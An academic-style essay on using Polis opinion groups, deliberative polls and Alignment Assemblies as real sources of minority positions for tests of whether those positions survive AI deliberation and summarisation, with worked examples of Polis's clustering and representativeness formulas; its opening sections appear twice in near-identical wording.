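# Opinion groups from Polis, deliberative polls and Alignment Assemblies as sources of minority positions

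## Why tests of minority survival need real minority positions

A minority position is a stance on a contested question that fewer than half of a stated set of people hold. Groups of AI agents now debate policy questions, and language models condense thousands of public comments into a page, so researchers have begun to ask what happens to minority positions in these processes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models in this role must represent minority viewpoints faithfully even while they aggregate toward the majority. A survival test checks this by putting a minority position into a deliberation or aggregation procedure and measuring what remains of it at the end. The source position is the written stance, taken from real data, that the test starts from.

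Take five AI agents that have to agree on a rule for whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of what an individual user wants. Four start in favour, and the fifth starts against because it holds that personal responsibility and individual liberty come first. After they argue for three rounds, a separate model writes a statement of the result, which is that the chatbot should serve the common good. The fifth agent's view appears nowhere in the statement, but that alone doesn't show that the view was lost during the discussion.

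### Deliberation and aggregation

The five agents went through both aggregation and deliberation, which political theorists distinguish. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) defines aggregation as merging different people's opinions into a single collective output, for example by counting votes. Deliberation is reasoned discussion of those opinions. List treats it as a procedure for communicating, typically before a collective decision, that is designed to promote talk about the options and the reasons for them, bring in different views, and keep the discussion civil. In *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation*, Mansbridge (2015) focuses on what participants do, which is to weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. List's definition is more practical for AI agents because a researcher can inspect how a discussion was set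 up, but would find it much harder to establish that a language model reflected on anything.

Either the discussion or the write-up can remove the fifth agent's view. If nobody changes position, the majority vote is four to one and the statement leaves out the dissent. If the fifth agent instead comes to agree with the others in the second round, the vote is five to zero and the statement reads exactly the same. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the agents' opinions after the discussion and before the write-up.

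The omission is not necessarily a fault either, because majority rule is supposed to drop the losing option. List recounts a serious defence of majority rule, May's theorem of 1952, which shows that it is the only way of choosing between two options that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds positively to votes. Anyone who objects that a majority decision left out a minority position has to say what else should have happened to it. Perfect agreement after discussion is more suspicious, since List notes that very few real organisations manage to decide by pure consensus (the Quakers are the usual example) and that most theorists don't expect deliberation to produce one.

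### Three meanings of survival

A position can survive in its holders, in the outcome or in the record. It survives in its holders if the people or agents who started with it still hold it at the end. It survives in the outcome if the final decision or statement reflects it. It survives in the record if a document shows that someone held it, whatever became of it.

The minority view among the five agents can survive in the agent that held it, in the final rule, in the write-up, or in almost any combination of these. The fifth agent may give its original answer when questioned alone afterwards, even though its view appears nowhere else. Or the others may win it over completely, while the final rule keeps a clause from an early draft that lets users opt out. Or the write-up may include a footnote about one agent's dissent, although that agent has since changed its mind and the rule ignores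 what it wanted.

Something close to this has happened with real people. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, turned the most widely accepted ones into a "constitution" of 75 principles, and trained a language model on it. Two of the statements that people voted on matched the two sides of the example above: the common good over individual preferences or rights, and individual liberty over collective welfare. Neither became part of the constitution. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, published both among its examples of conflicting statements that lacked consensus across the opinion groups, the clusters of participants who had voted alike. Both positions are therefore on record, but we can't learn from the votes whether the people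 who agreed with them still do.

The outcome is harder to judge. The constitution contains one principle in favour of encouraging the common good and another in favour of respecting human autonomy, but it does not rank one over the other, and that ranking was the whole disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of each other and left the trade-offs to the model. A test that searched the constitution for the words "common good" would count the position as having survived. I think that misreads what its supporters wanted, and an automated scorer could easily make this mistake.

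## Why tests of minority survival need real minority positions

A minority position is a stance on a contested question that fewer than half of a specified group of people hold. Groups of AI agents now debate policy questions, and language models condense thousands of public comments into a page, so researchers have begun to ask what happens to minority positions in the process. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models must represent minority viewpoints faithfully even while they aggregate toward the majority. In a survival test, a researcher checks this by putting a minority position into a deliberation or aggregation procedure and measuring what is left of it at the end. The source position is the written stance, taken from real data, that the test starts from.

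In one example, five AI agents have to agree on a rule about whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of what an individual user wants. Four start in favour, and the fifth starts against because it puts personal responsibility and individual liberty first. After three rounds of argument, a separate model writes a statement that the chatbot should serve the common good. The statement omits the fifth agent's view, but that alone doesn't show that the minority position was lost during the discussion.

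### Deliberation and aggregation

The five agents went through two processes that political theorists distinguish, aggregation and deliberation. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, defines aggregation as merging different people's opinions into a single collective output, for example by counting votes. Deliberation is reasoned discussion of those opinions. List treats it as a procedure in which people communicate, typically before a collective decision, in a setting designed to promote talk about the options and the reasons for them, bring in different views, and keep the discussion civil. Mansbridge (2015), in *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation*, emphasizes what participants do, which is weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in a matter of common concern. List's definition is more practical for AI agents because a researcher can inspect how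 a discussion was set up, but it is much harder to establish that a language model reflected on anything.

Either the discussion or the vote can remove the fifth agent's view. If nobody changes position, the majority wins four to one and the statement leaves out the dissent. If the fifth agent adopts the majority view in the second round, the vote is five to nil and the statement reads exactly the same. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the agents' opinions after the discussion and before the write-up.

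The omission is not necessarily a fault, since majority rule is supposed to drop the losing option. List recounts a serious defence of this rule, May's theorem of 1952. The theorem shows that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds positively to votes. Anyone who objects that a majority decision dropped a minority position has to say what should have happened to it instead. Perfect agreement after discussion is more suspicious than a lost minority position, because very few real organisations manage to decide by pure consensus (List gives the Quakers as the usual example) and most theorists don't count on deliberation to produce it.

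### Three meanings of survival

A position can survive in its holders, in the outcome or in the record. It survives in its holders if the people or agents who started with it still hold it at the end. It survives in the outcome if the final decision or statement reflects it. It survives in the record if a document records that someone held it, whatever happened to it later.

Among the five agents, the fifth agent's view can survive in the agent itself, the final rule or the write-up, in almost any combination. The agent may give its original answer when questioned alone afterwards, even if the view survives nowhere else. Or the others may persuade it completely, while the final rule keeps a clause from an early draft that lets users opt out. Or the write-up may mention its dissent in a footnote, though the agent has since changed its mind and the rule doesn't reflect its original view.

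Something close to this has happened with real people. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, turned the most widely accepted ones into a "constitution" of 75 principles, and trained a language model on it. Two of the statements matched the two sides of the example above, one putting the common good over individual preferences or rights and the other putting individual liberty over collective welfare, and neither was included. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, published both as examples of conflicting statements that lacked consensus across the opinion groups, the clusters of participants who had voted alike. Both positions therefore survive in the record, but the votes don't show whether the people who agreed with them still do.

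It is harder to judge whether the position survived. The constitution contains separate principles in favour of encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy, but it leaves out the ranking of one over the other, which was the whole disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of each other and left the trade-offs to the model. A test that searched the constitution for the words "common good" would find that the position had survived, and its supporters would have good reason to object.

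A test can also ask the people who hold a minority position whether the outcome represents them, rather than search the outcome for their words. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents based on lawmakers read a draft of their party's collective statement, rate how well it represents their own viewpoints, and identify what it should preserve, add or correct. The paper then groups the ratings by faction to see whether the statement covers the party's internal diversity. This measures whether a position survives in the outcome, provided the agents still hold their original views. If the discussion has changed their views, a high rating shows only that the statement represents what they think now.

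*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) separates the group from its members, though for facts rather than positions. Each agent starts with its own set of facts, and the measure of overlap between the facts before and after is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

The system-level score pools all agents' facts before comparing them. The agent-level score compares each agent with its own starting set and takes the average. The two can differ widely. Suppose five agents start with one fact each, and after the discussion one agent lists all five facts while the other four list none. The system-level score is 1, but the agent-level score is 0.04, because the agent with the full list scores one fifth and the rest score zero. The scores would show a similar gap if one note-taker preserved a minority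 position after everyone who held it had dropped it.

It can be hard to tell from a language model's statements whether it still holds a position. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave four models factual questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Nobody in the conversation named the country. Scripted peers then unanimously asserted a wrong answer, and some agents went along. As these agents answered, Ni and Zou decoded the model's internal activations and looked for the unstated step among the top hundred candidate tokens (words or pieces of words). In Qwen3.5-4B, it appeared 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The gap was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. At least some of the agents that went along therefore still carried the premise of their old answer.

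Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief, and questions about capitals have right answers, which questions about liberty may not. Still, the finding complicates any test that counts survivors by asking agents what they think in front of the others. Such a count does not separate agents that found the arguments persuasive from agents that conformed by changing their stated opinion because of what the others said they thought.

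### What counts as a minority

A minority position is a view on a particular question that a minority of a given set of people hold. Unlike members of an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority, the people who hold it need have nothing else in common. For example, Anthropic reports leaving out the statement "AI should be an ordained minister" because overall agreement was low, but the people who agreed with it may well have voted with the majority on everything else. One of the seed statements that Huang and colleagues used to start the vote was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. That statement is about demographic minorities, but it is a minority position only if a minority of participants agreed with it.

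Participants could agree, disagree or pass, so support for a statement and opposition to it can both be minority positions, as when 40% agree, 35% disagree and 25% pass. A statement can also fail to reach consensus across opinion groups even though most participants agree with it, if a large group strongly supports it and a small group strongly opposes it. The common-good and liberty statements failed to reach consensus across groups, but one would have to check the votes to know whether either is a minority position.

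Political philosophers worry most about a third case, the group that loses every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a persistent minority and gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example. It distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny because the majority may sincerely try to treat the group well, by its own standards, while the group still never gets its way. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that standard accounts of majority rule fail to explain the inequality persistent minorities face because those accounts overlook the power that numbers give. Losing every vote, unlike losing one, is arguably not an ordinary part of democratic life. A survival test with a single question therefore can't detect a persistent minority, and would need to follow the same people across many questions to do so.

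### What a source position needs

If a researcher typed the fifth agent's dissent into the prompt, its disappearance shows how one sentence fared against four others, and it is unclear what we should conclude from that about people. Five requirements make the result easier to interpret.

1. **Real holders.** Some actual people took this stance, so there is somebody whose view the procedure can lose, and somebody against whom to check the agent's version of it.
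2. **Real opposition.** Other people in the same population rejected it. Low agreement isn't enough, because a statement that most people passed on may have puzzled them.
3. **A coherent text.** An agent needs something it can state and defend. A row of votes on thirty statements has to become prose first, and whoever writes the prose makes choices.
4. **A known share of a known population.** One dissenter among five is 20%. If 45% of the public holds the view, the test has made it look far more isolated than it is.
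5. **Recorded reasons.** Deliberation works on reasons. An agent that has only the word "disagree" will make up its own arguments, and if they lose, that may reflect badly on the model and not at all on the position.

Most of the positions that are easy to get fail on several of these.

| | Written by researchers | Generated personas | Ordinary survey items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real holders | Usually none | None, unless modelled on a real person | Yes |
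| Real opposition | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, if respondents could reject the view |
| Coherent text | Yes | Yes | Thin: a question and a chosen answer |
| Known share | Set by the researcher | Set by the researcher | Yes, if the sample is sound |
| Recorded reasons | Invented | Invented by a model | Seldom |

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), one of several studies in which agents abandon assigned minority views, shows the problem with assuming that positions are opposed. Seven agents ranked policy options, each from a value perspective that Sela had defined, such as a focus on security or a tolerance for risk. Certain pairs of perspectives should in theory disagree. On a child-welfare question, with every agent running on the same model, intensive family support won all 25 runs. The shared model may have suppressed a real disagreement, or security-minded and risk-tolerant people might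 both pick that option anyway, since it offered more resources per family, as Sela knew when choosing the scenario. Because the perspectives don't come from real people who could be asked, nobody can tell how much disagreement there was in the first place.

The shares in that study were also partly accidental. Three of the seven agents ended up with the security perspective, and creativity got no agent of its own because two traits tied and their order in a Python dictionary decided between them. Sela reports this, and it doesn't undermine the study's intended comparison between models. But it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know how a view held by 14% of people fares.

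Generated personas are fictional people, with an age, a job and some political views, whom a model plays. They add detail, but no real person holds their positions. OpinionQA, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues used to compare their models with US political opinion, adapts public opinion surveys, so its answers come from real people. But multiple-choice answers give an agent little material for an argument. Free-form answers provide more. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 of them, from 300 US participants on each of ten questions, and found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority stances.

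A statement written by researchers can still express a real position. The research team wrote both the common-good and liberty statements as seed statements, before voting opened, and both gained real supporters and opponents when participants voted.

### Three public sources

Polis is open-source software for large public consultations and has been used for digital policy in Taiwan. Participants post short comments and vote on each other's. As *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes it, the software clusters people by their voting patterns and shows how much support each comment has in each cluster.

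The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) created the Alignment Assemblies in 2023 to work out how public input could shape AI development. One of them was the chatbot constitution. Its participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes in response to the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023).

Deliberative polls start from a random sample of the public, which List puts at 130 to 350 people. Organisers interview them on a policy issue, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend to discuss it in groups, and then ask them the same questions again. Of the three sources, only deliberative polls measure the same people's opinions before and after discussion by design, though which of the two measurements a survival test should start from is disputed.

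## How Polis forms opinion groups and what position a group holds

Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups based on their votes on short statements. A researcher who needs minority positions could record the views of the smaller groups, but this only works if each group holds a definite position. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software forms groups from votes. Most of the steps discard some of what the participants expressed.

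### From votes to a map

The organisers write an open prompt and can add a few seed statements. Participants vote on one statement at a time, in a partly random order, and can't reply to each other. Moderators may remove statements that are irrelevant, unclear or too similar to an earlier one.

Polis records the votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells stay empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement. A 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan attracted close to 2,000 people and nearly 200 statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants voted on an average of 10.57 statements, or about 5% of the total.

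Polis fills each empty cell with the average of other people's votes on the same statement. Before that, it drops everyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, since the averages would otherwise bunch them together in the middle of the map. This rule and the moderators reduced the Uber table to 1,238 people and 98 statements. Even if all of the roughly 21,000 votes fell inside the smaller table, more than four fifths of its cells would have no vote.

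A small example shows what happens next. Eight people vote on three statements about a chatbot: that it should put the common good first, that it should put individual liberty first, and that it should admit when it is unsure. (Polis itself needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements.)

| | Common good first | Liberty first | Admit uncertainty | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
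| Ana, Ben, Cho | +1 | −1 | +1 | (0.71, 0.50) |
| Dee | +1 | −1 | −1 | (0.71, −1.50) |
| Eli, Fay | +1 | −1 | no vote | (0.87, 0.00) |
| Gus | −1 | +1 | +1 | (−2.12, 0.50) |
| Hal | −1 | +1 | 0 | (−2.12, −0.50) |

The column averages are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Eli and Fay didn't vote on the third statement, so Polis fills in 0.5 for each of them, a mild agreement that neither expressed. Polis then subtracts the column average from every cell, which turns those two filled cells into zeros.

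Polis draws the map using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the participants differ most, and then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. In the example, everyone who agrees with the first statement disagrees with the second, so the first line runs from liberty to the common good. A person's place on it is the first cell minus the second, divided by √2. That gives (0.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.71 for Ana and (−1.5 − 1.5)/√2 = −2.12 for Gus. A person's place on the second line depends only on the third statement. The first line accounts for 77% of the variance among the eight people and the second for 23%, so the map loses none of it.

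One correction remains. Filled cells pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre, and Polis pushes them back out by multiplying their coordinates by

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C_p}}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person $p$ voted on. For Eli and Fay the factor is √(3/2), or 1.22, which moves them from 0.71 to 0.87. They now appear more committed to the common good than Ana does, although they voted exactly as she did on both statements. Small and colleagues themselves call this way of handling missing votes somewhat ad hoc.

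Real opinions fit a flat map much less well. In the Uber consultation, the first line captured 22% of the variance and the second 6.2%, so the map left out nearly 72%. The first line separated supporters of Uber from opponents, and the second seemed to follow attitudes to regulation, which most people favoured. Small and colleagues noticed on the map that the strongest opponents of regulation tended to be firmly for or firmly against Uber. People who opposed regulation stood on both sides of the main divide, and no opinion group corresponded to them, although their view would make a good source position for a survival test.

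### From the map to groups

Polis forms the groups with k-means, an algorithm that requires the number of groups, K, to be set in advance. It puts K centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats this until nobody changes group. Polis first runs it with K set to 100, mainly so that the display has less data to update when new votes arrive. It then runs k-means again on the resulting small clusters, with K at 2, 3, 4 and 5.

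To choose among the four results, Polis uses the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the next one. For one person it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of the person's own group and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the person fits well, and a value near 0 means that they could almost as well belong elsewhere.

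With two groups, the first six people in the example form one and Gus and Hal form the other. Dee's average distance is 1.80 from her own group and 3.23 from the other, so her value is (3.23 − 1.80)/3.23 = 0.44, the lowest of the eight. The average over everyone is 0.72. With three groups, Dee is in a group of one, which scores 0 by convention, and the average falls to 0.68. The average is even lower with four or five groups, so Polis would use two. In a live conversation, a new value of K has to score highest four times in a row before the display changes.

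Dee was the only person to reject the statement about uncertainty, yet she belongs to a group in which everyone else who voted on it agreed with it. Polis puts every participant in one of at most five groups. A minority position can therefore have its own group only if the people who hold it are close together on the map, which depends on how they voted on the other statements.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, is open about this in *Opinion Groups*. It describes k-means as old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, and says that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It keeps the method because the results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. That is a reasonable choice for software that wants to show participants where they stand, though a researcher who later treats the groups as facts about the public is asking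 more of them. (How reliably the same groups come back is a separate problem.)

### Which statements represent a group

Polis describes each group through its representative statements, the ones on which its members vote most differently from everyone else. For a group $g$, a statement $c$ and a vote $v$, such as agree, the software first estimates the probability that a member votes that way:

$$P_v(g,c) = \frac{1+N_v(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

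Here $N_v(g,c)$ counts the members who cast vote $v$ on the statement, and $N(g,c)$ counts the members who voted on it at all. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and keep it away from 0 and 1 when few people have. The representativeness of the statement is the estimate for the group divided by the same estimate for everybody outside it, $\bar g$:

$$R_v(g,c) = \frac{P_v(g,c)}{P_v(\bar g,c)}$$

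Gus and Hal both agree that liberty should come first, so the estimate for their group is (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. None of the other six agree, which gives (1 + 0)/(2 + 6) = 0.125, so the ratio of the two estimates is 6. For the statement about uncertainty, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 0.75, so agreement with it is slightly less typical of these two than of the rest.

Polis then multiplies the ratio by a test statistic, $z$, which is larger when the difference is less likely to be due to chance. It ranks statements by the product, considering statements the group rejects only if it finds none that the group agrees with.

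A high ratio doesn't require that most of the group agree. Suppose that a group of 200 and the other 600 participants all vote on two statements:

| | Agree inside the group | Agree outside | R | z | R × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber should leave the country | 60 of 200 | 30 of 600 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 57 |
| All drivers should have insurance | 180 of 200 | 420 of 600 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 7 |

The published formula scores the first statement as far more representative of the group, although 70% of the group didn't agree with it. An agent that received it as the group's position would defend a view that most of the group doesn't share. Researchers can easily avoid this by checking the percentages for each group in Polis's reports and using only statements that a majority of the group agreed with. They need to make this check themselves, because they may take the word "representative" to mean that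 it has already been done.

A statement can be representative of a group without being something the group cares about, or even an opinion. Two of the ten statements that best represented the pro-Uber group in Taiwan were that the voter had ridden with Uber at surge prices and had used Uber abroad. Uber's supporters understandably agreed with these more often than taxi drivers did. The statements help to show who was in the group, but they aren't positions anyone could argue for.

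A group's apparent position also depends on how statements are worded. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to disagree that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could be better. The two groups disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough, yet both wanted fair regulation and compulsory insurance. A researcher who relied only on the anti-Uber group's representative statements would report its demand to shut UberX down immediately and its complaints about unfair competition. They would miss its acceptance of Uber as an incentive for taxis to improve, because that view didn't distinguish it from the other group.

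### Whether a group holds a position at all

The natural repair is to ignore distinctiveness and take the majority view within the group on each statement. This works for one statement at a time. It can go wrong as soon as several statements belong together, as it does for these three voters:

| | Chatbots influence elections | Whatever influences elections needs a licence | Chatbots need a licence |
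|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Second voter | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Third voter | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Majority | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. None of the three voters holds this contradictory combination. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit studied this problem, which is called the discursive dilemma. An agent that had to defend the majority's three verdicts would probably drop one to remove the contradiction, and whichever it dropped, it would then be defending one voter's position instead of the group's.

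If the three statements were unrelated, the majority's verdicts would be consistent, but there would still be no voter who shared all three verdicts. This can happen even with large majorities. If 90% of a group agrees with each of ten statements, every member could reject exactly one, so that nobody agrees with all ten.

If the shares of the group that don't accept each verdict add up to less than 100%, at least one member must accept all the verdicts, because there aren't enough dissenters for every member to be one. In the example above, a third of the group dissents from each verdict, so the shares add up to exactly 100% and there is no such guarantee. If three statements each have 80% support, the shares add up to 60%, so at least 40% of the group must accept all three. This assumes that everyone voted on every statement. In Polis, participants can see different statements, so the 80%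 who support one may be largely different people from the 80% who support another.

Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, make a similar complaint that the statements Polis picks to represent a cluster may be inconsistent. They also found apparent contradictions within individual voters. They marked which of eight statements from a Polis conversation about Canadian electoral reform conflict with each other. Of the 187 sets of approvals they list, 14 include both the statement that the first-past-the-post system leads to more stable governance and the statement that proportional representation leads to fewer wild policy swings and longer-lasting policies.

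Some of those 14 people may not have contradicted themselves. Bernreiter and colleagues specified the conflicts by hand, and someone could consistently think that one system produces stable governments and the other produces stable policies. Votes alone cannot distinguish a confused participant from one with a subtle but consistent view.

Their own method selects several sets of statements, each free of internal conflict and able to answer the objections in other statements. It then measures what share of the statements each voter approved are in the best-fitting set. A voter who approved three statements, two of which are in the set, is two-thirds represented. This comes closer to what a survival test needs, because an agent could defend each set without contradicting itself. But a moderator, the participants or a text-mining program has to determine which statements conflict, and the best-fitting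 set may contain statements that the voter never approved.

Votes also leave out people's reasons. One person may want UberX shut down because she worries about safety, and another because he drives a taxi, but both cast the same vote. Some statements do include a reason. One of the Canadian statements favours the single transferable vote over a rival system because the single transferable vote doesn't explicitly enshrine parties in the electoral system. Agreeing with such a statement doesn't show whether the reason persuaded the voter or the voter had already reached the conclusion on other grounds.

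Polis votes also don't record how strongly people hold their views. Agreement counts as +1 whether the voter strongly supports a statement or merely has no objection to it, and a pass may come from someone who is torn, uninformed or bored. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them. Without such marks, a minority that cares deeply about a question looks the same as one that barely noticed it, so a survival test based on the votes can't give its agents the right degree of stubbornness.

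### Minorities without clusters

One can find minorities in a vote matrix without forming opinion groups. Halpern and colleagues treat the statements as candidates in an election and a summary of the conversation as a committee, a slate of $k$ statements that should represent $n$ voters. Choosing the $k$ statements with the most support can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, every place goes to the first set.

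Polis's opinion groups partly address this problem, but Halpern and colleagues point out that they come with no guarantee. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, offers a guarantee called justified representation. It is based on the idea that when $n$ voters share $k$ places, any $n/k$ of them who agree on something are entitled to one place. A slate satisfies justified representation if every set of at least $n/k$ voters who all agree with the same statement includes at least one person who agrees with a statement on the slate.

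With 100 voters and ten places, the condition applies to any ten voters who agree on a statement. The 49 in the example qualify, so a slate drawn entirely from the majority's statements fails. A slate that satisfies only one of the 49 also fails, because the other 48 are still more than ten voters who agree on a statement. The slate has to satisfy enough voters that no ten of those left unsatisfied agree on a statement.

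A stronger version, extended justified representation, takes the size of the minority into account. If a set of voters is large enough for $\ell$ places and all of them agree with the same $\ell$ statements, at least one of them must agree with at least $\ell$ statements on the slate. The 49 voters are enough for four places and the 51 for five, so a slate with five statements from each side would meet the requirement for both sides.

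This lets a researcher define a minority as any large enough set of voters who agree with the same statement, without relying on maps, centres or silhouettes. One person can belong to several minorities. The opponents of regulation in the Uber consultation would count as one if enough of them agreed with a statement opposing regulation, whatever they thought of Uber. But the method counts only agreement, so it would still miss the position of Dee, who disagreed with a statement that most people liked. To include her position, a researcher has to treat a vote against a statement as support for its opposite. That seems fair for a simple claim, but less so for one that makes two points at once.

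The researcher still has to choose $k$, the number of places, which determines how small a minority can be and still qualify. The threshold is 10% of voters with ten places and 5% with twenty. But the choice is explicit, so anyone who disagrees with it can repeat the count with another value.

Justified representation is less useful for judging whether a minority position has survived. It guarantees that people find a statement they agree with, but that statement may not be one that distinguishes them from the majority. If all 100 voters agree that drivers should have insurance, a ten-statement slate that includes this statement satisfies the condition for everyone, and the other nine places can go to the majority. In their experiments, Halpern and colleagues removed every statement with more than 60% approval, because several Polis conversations contained statements that almost everyone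 approved, which made representation trivially easy.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, raise a related objection. When seven opinions are chosen, two very popular ones may satisfy justified representation, and nothing constrains the other five. They use a balanced version of justified representation that assigns each selected opinion about the same number of people, and add a rule against near-duplicates. On data from Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis, no method was best on every democratic criterion, but theirs offered the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when the slate was small. Even so, a position held by 3% of participants is not guaranteed a place on a slate of five.

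### What missing votes do to the alternative

Halpern and colleagues' main result is about how many votes it takes to find a representative slate when each person sees only a few statements. They first show that methods that fix in advance which statements to show to whom are impractical, because they need too many queries. Each query asks about a limited set of statements. For a slate of two, the number of queries needed to guarantee justified representation grows at least with the square of the number of statements. For some larger slates, it grows at least with the eleventh power.

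The argument for the slate of two uses three statements among many. Half of the voters agree only with the first, and the other half agree with both the second and the third, so each has 50% support. A slate of two must include the first statement, or half of the voters will have no statement they agree with. But if no voter votes on more than one of the three, the votes look the same for all three, and the best anyone can do is pick two at random, which includes the first statement two times in three. To learn that the second and third statements have the same supporters, someone has to ask the same people about both.

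The Uber consultation had 98 statements, which make 4,753 pairs. A person who votes on ten statements covers 45 of those pairs. If 1,238 people each voted on ten statements and their votes were spread evenly, about twelve people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. The statements also make 152,096 combinations of three, and about one person would have voted on all three statements in any given combination.

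The solution is to use earlier votes to choose what later participants see, so that promising statements are shown more often. Halpern and colleagues prove that with such an adaptive method, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* for a different goal, maximising the number of people who agree with at least one statement on the slate.

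Halpern and colleagues also tested their method on 13 Polis datasets, with slates of five, seven and ten statements and 20 votes per person. In 83% of cases, the best version met a condition that guarantees extended justified representation, and it came reasonably close in the others. Choosing the most popular statements fell short of the condition in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. Because most of the votes in the real datasets were missing, the researchers first had to estimate them with a statistical model. The results therefore show that the method works on plausible opinions, some of which were estimated rather than expressed by participants.

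None of this helps a researcher who downloads an old Polis conversation, because it's too late to ask the participants anything else. But a researcher who only needs to estimate how many people hold one minority position can use the votes on that statement alone. Claiming that the same people hold three positions together requires participants who voted on all three statements, and there are few of them. A single statement with its vote count is therefore a much safer source position than an opinion group's profile, even though the profile gives an agent more to talk about.

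*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample judged how well summaries represented their concerns. The trial compared Polis's clustering method with a method from social choice theory and one from argumentation theory that aims for consistency. Participants consistently felt better represented by the social-choice summaries than by Polis's, although Venkat thinks the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it suits real consultations. The result is a good reason to prefer that method for summaries. It is weaker evidence for survival tests, where the ratings of small minorities matter most, because average satisfaction can rise even when a small minority finds its position missing.

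## Whether the opinion groups are stable

Although it is hard to say what an opinion group believes, researchers who want an agent to defend more than one statement may still use these groups. They then need to know how stable the groups are, meaning how far Polis would find the same groups again if the data, settings or statements changed. A grouping can be stable under one change but not another, and each kind of instability weakens a source position in a different way.

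| What changes | What it means for a source position if the groups change too |
|---|---|
| The random start: the software runs again on the same votes | The position is an accident of one run, and other researchers may not be able to recover it |
| The participants: other people from the same population take part | The position may reflect a handful of individuals, and its share is unreliable |
| The missing votes: the same people vote on a different selection of statements | People may be in the group because of votes the software filled in, and may not hold the position |
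| The number of groups | The minority can appear, merge or split although nobody has changed their mind |
| The pool of statements | The position depends on what was put to the vote, and other minorities may be missing because nobody could vote for their view |

### The same votes, a different grouping

Most of the evidence comes from Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse*, a single-author preprint from August 2026. Gelauff collected the records of 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear beginning and end. These 119 contain about 6.9 million votes, and the median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The dataset will only become available when the final version appears, so other researchers have had little chance to check the numbers. The preprint also contains small inconsistencies, such as listing a recorded moderation policy for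 all 119 conversations in one place and for only 115 in another. The sample is limited to conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

Gelauff compared the number of groups that Polis reported with the number it would have chosen by clustering the final votes from scratch under the same rules.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
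|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

The reported and recomputed numbers of groups matched in 70 of the 112 conversations for which Gelauff had both. The recomputation gave more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. The 33 conversations may contain minorities that Polis had merged into larger groups, or the recomputation may have split groups that had no real division. Even where the numbers match, the groups may contain different people.

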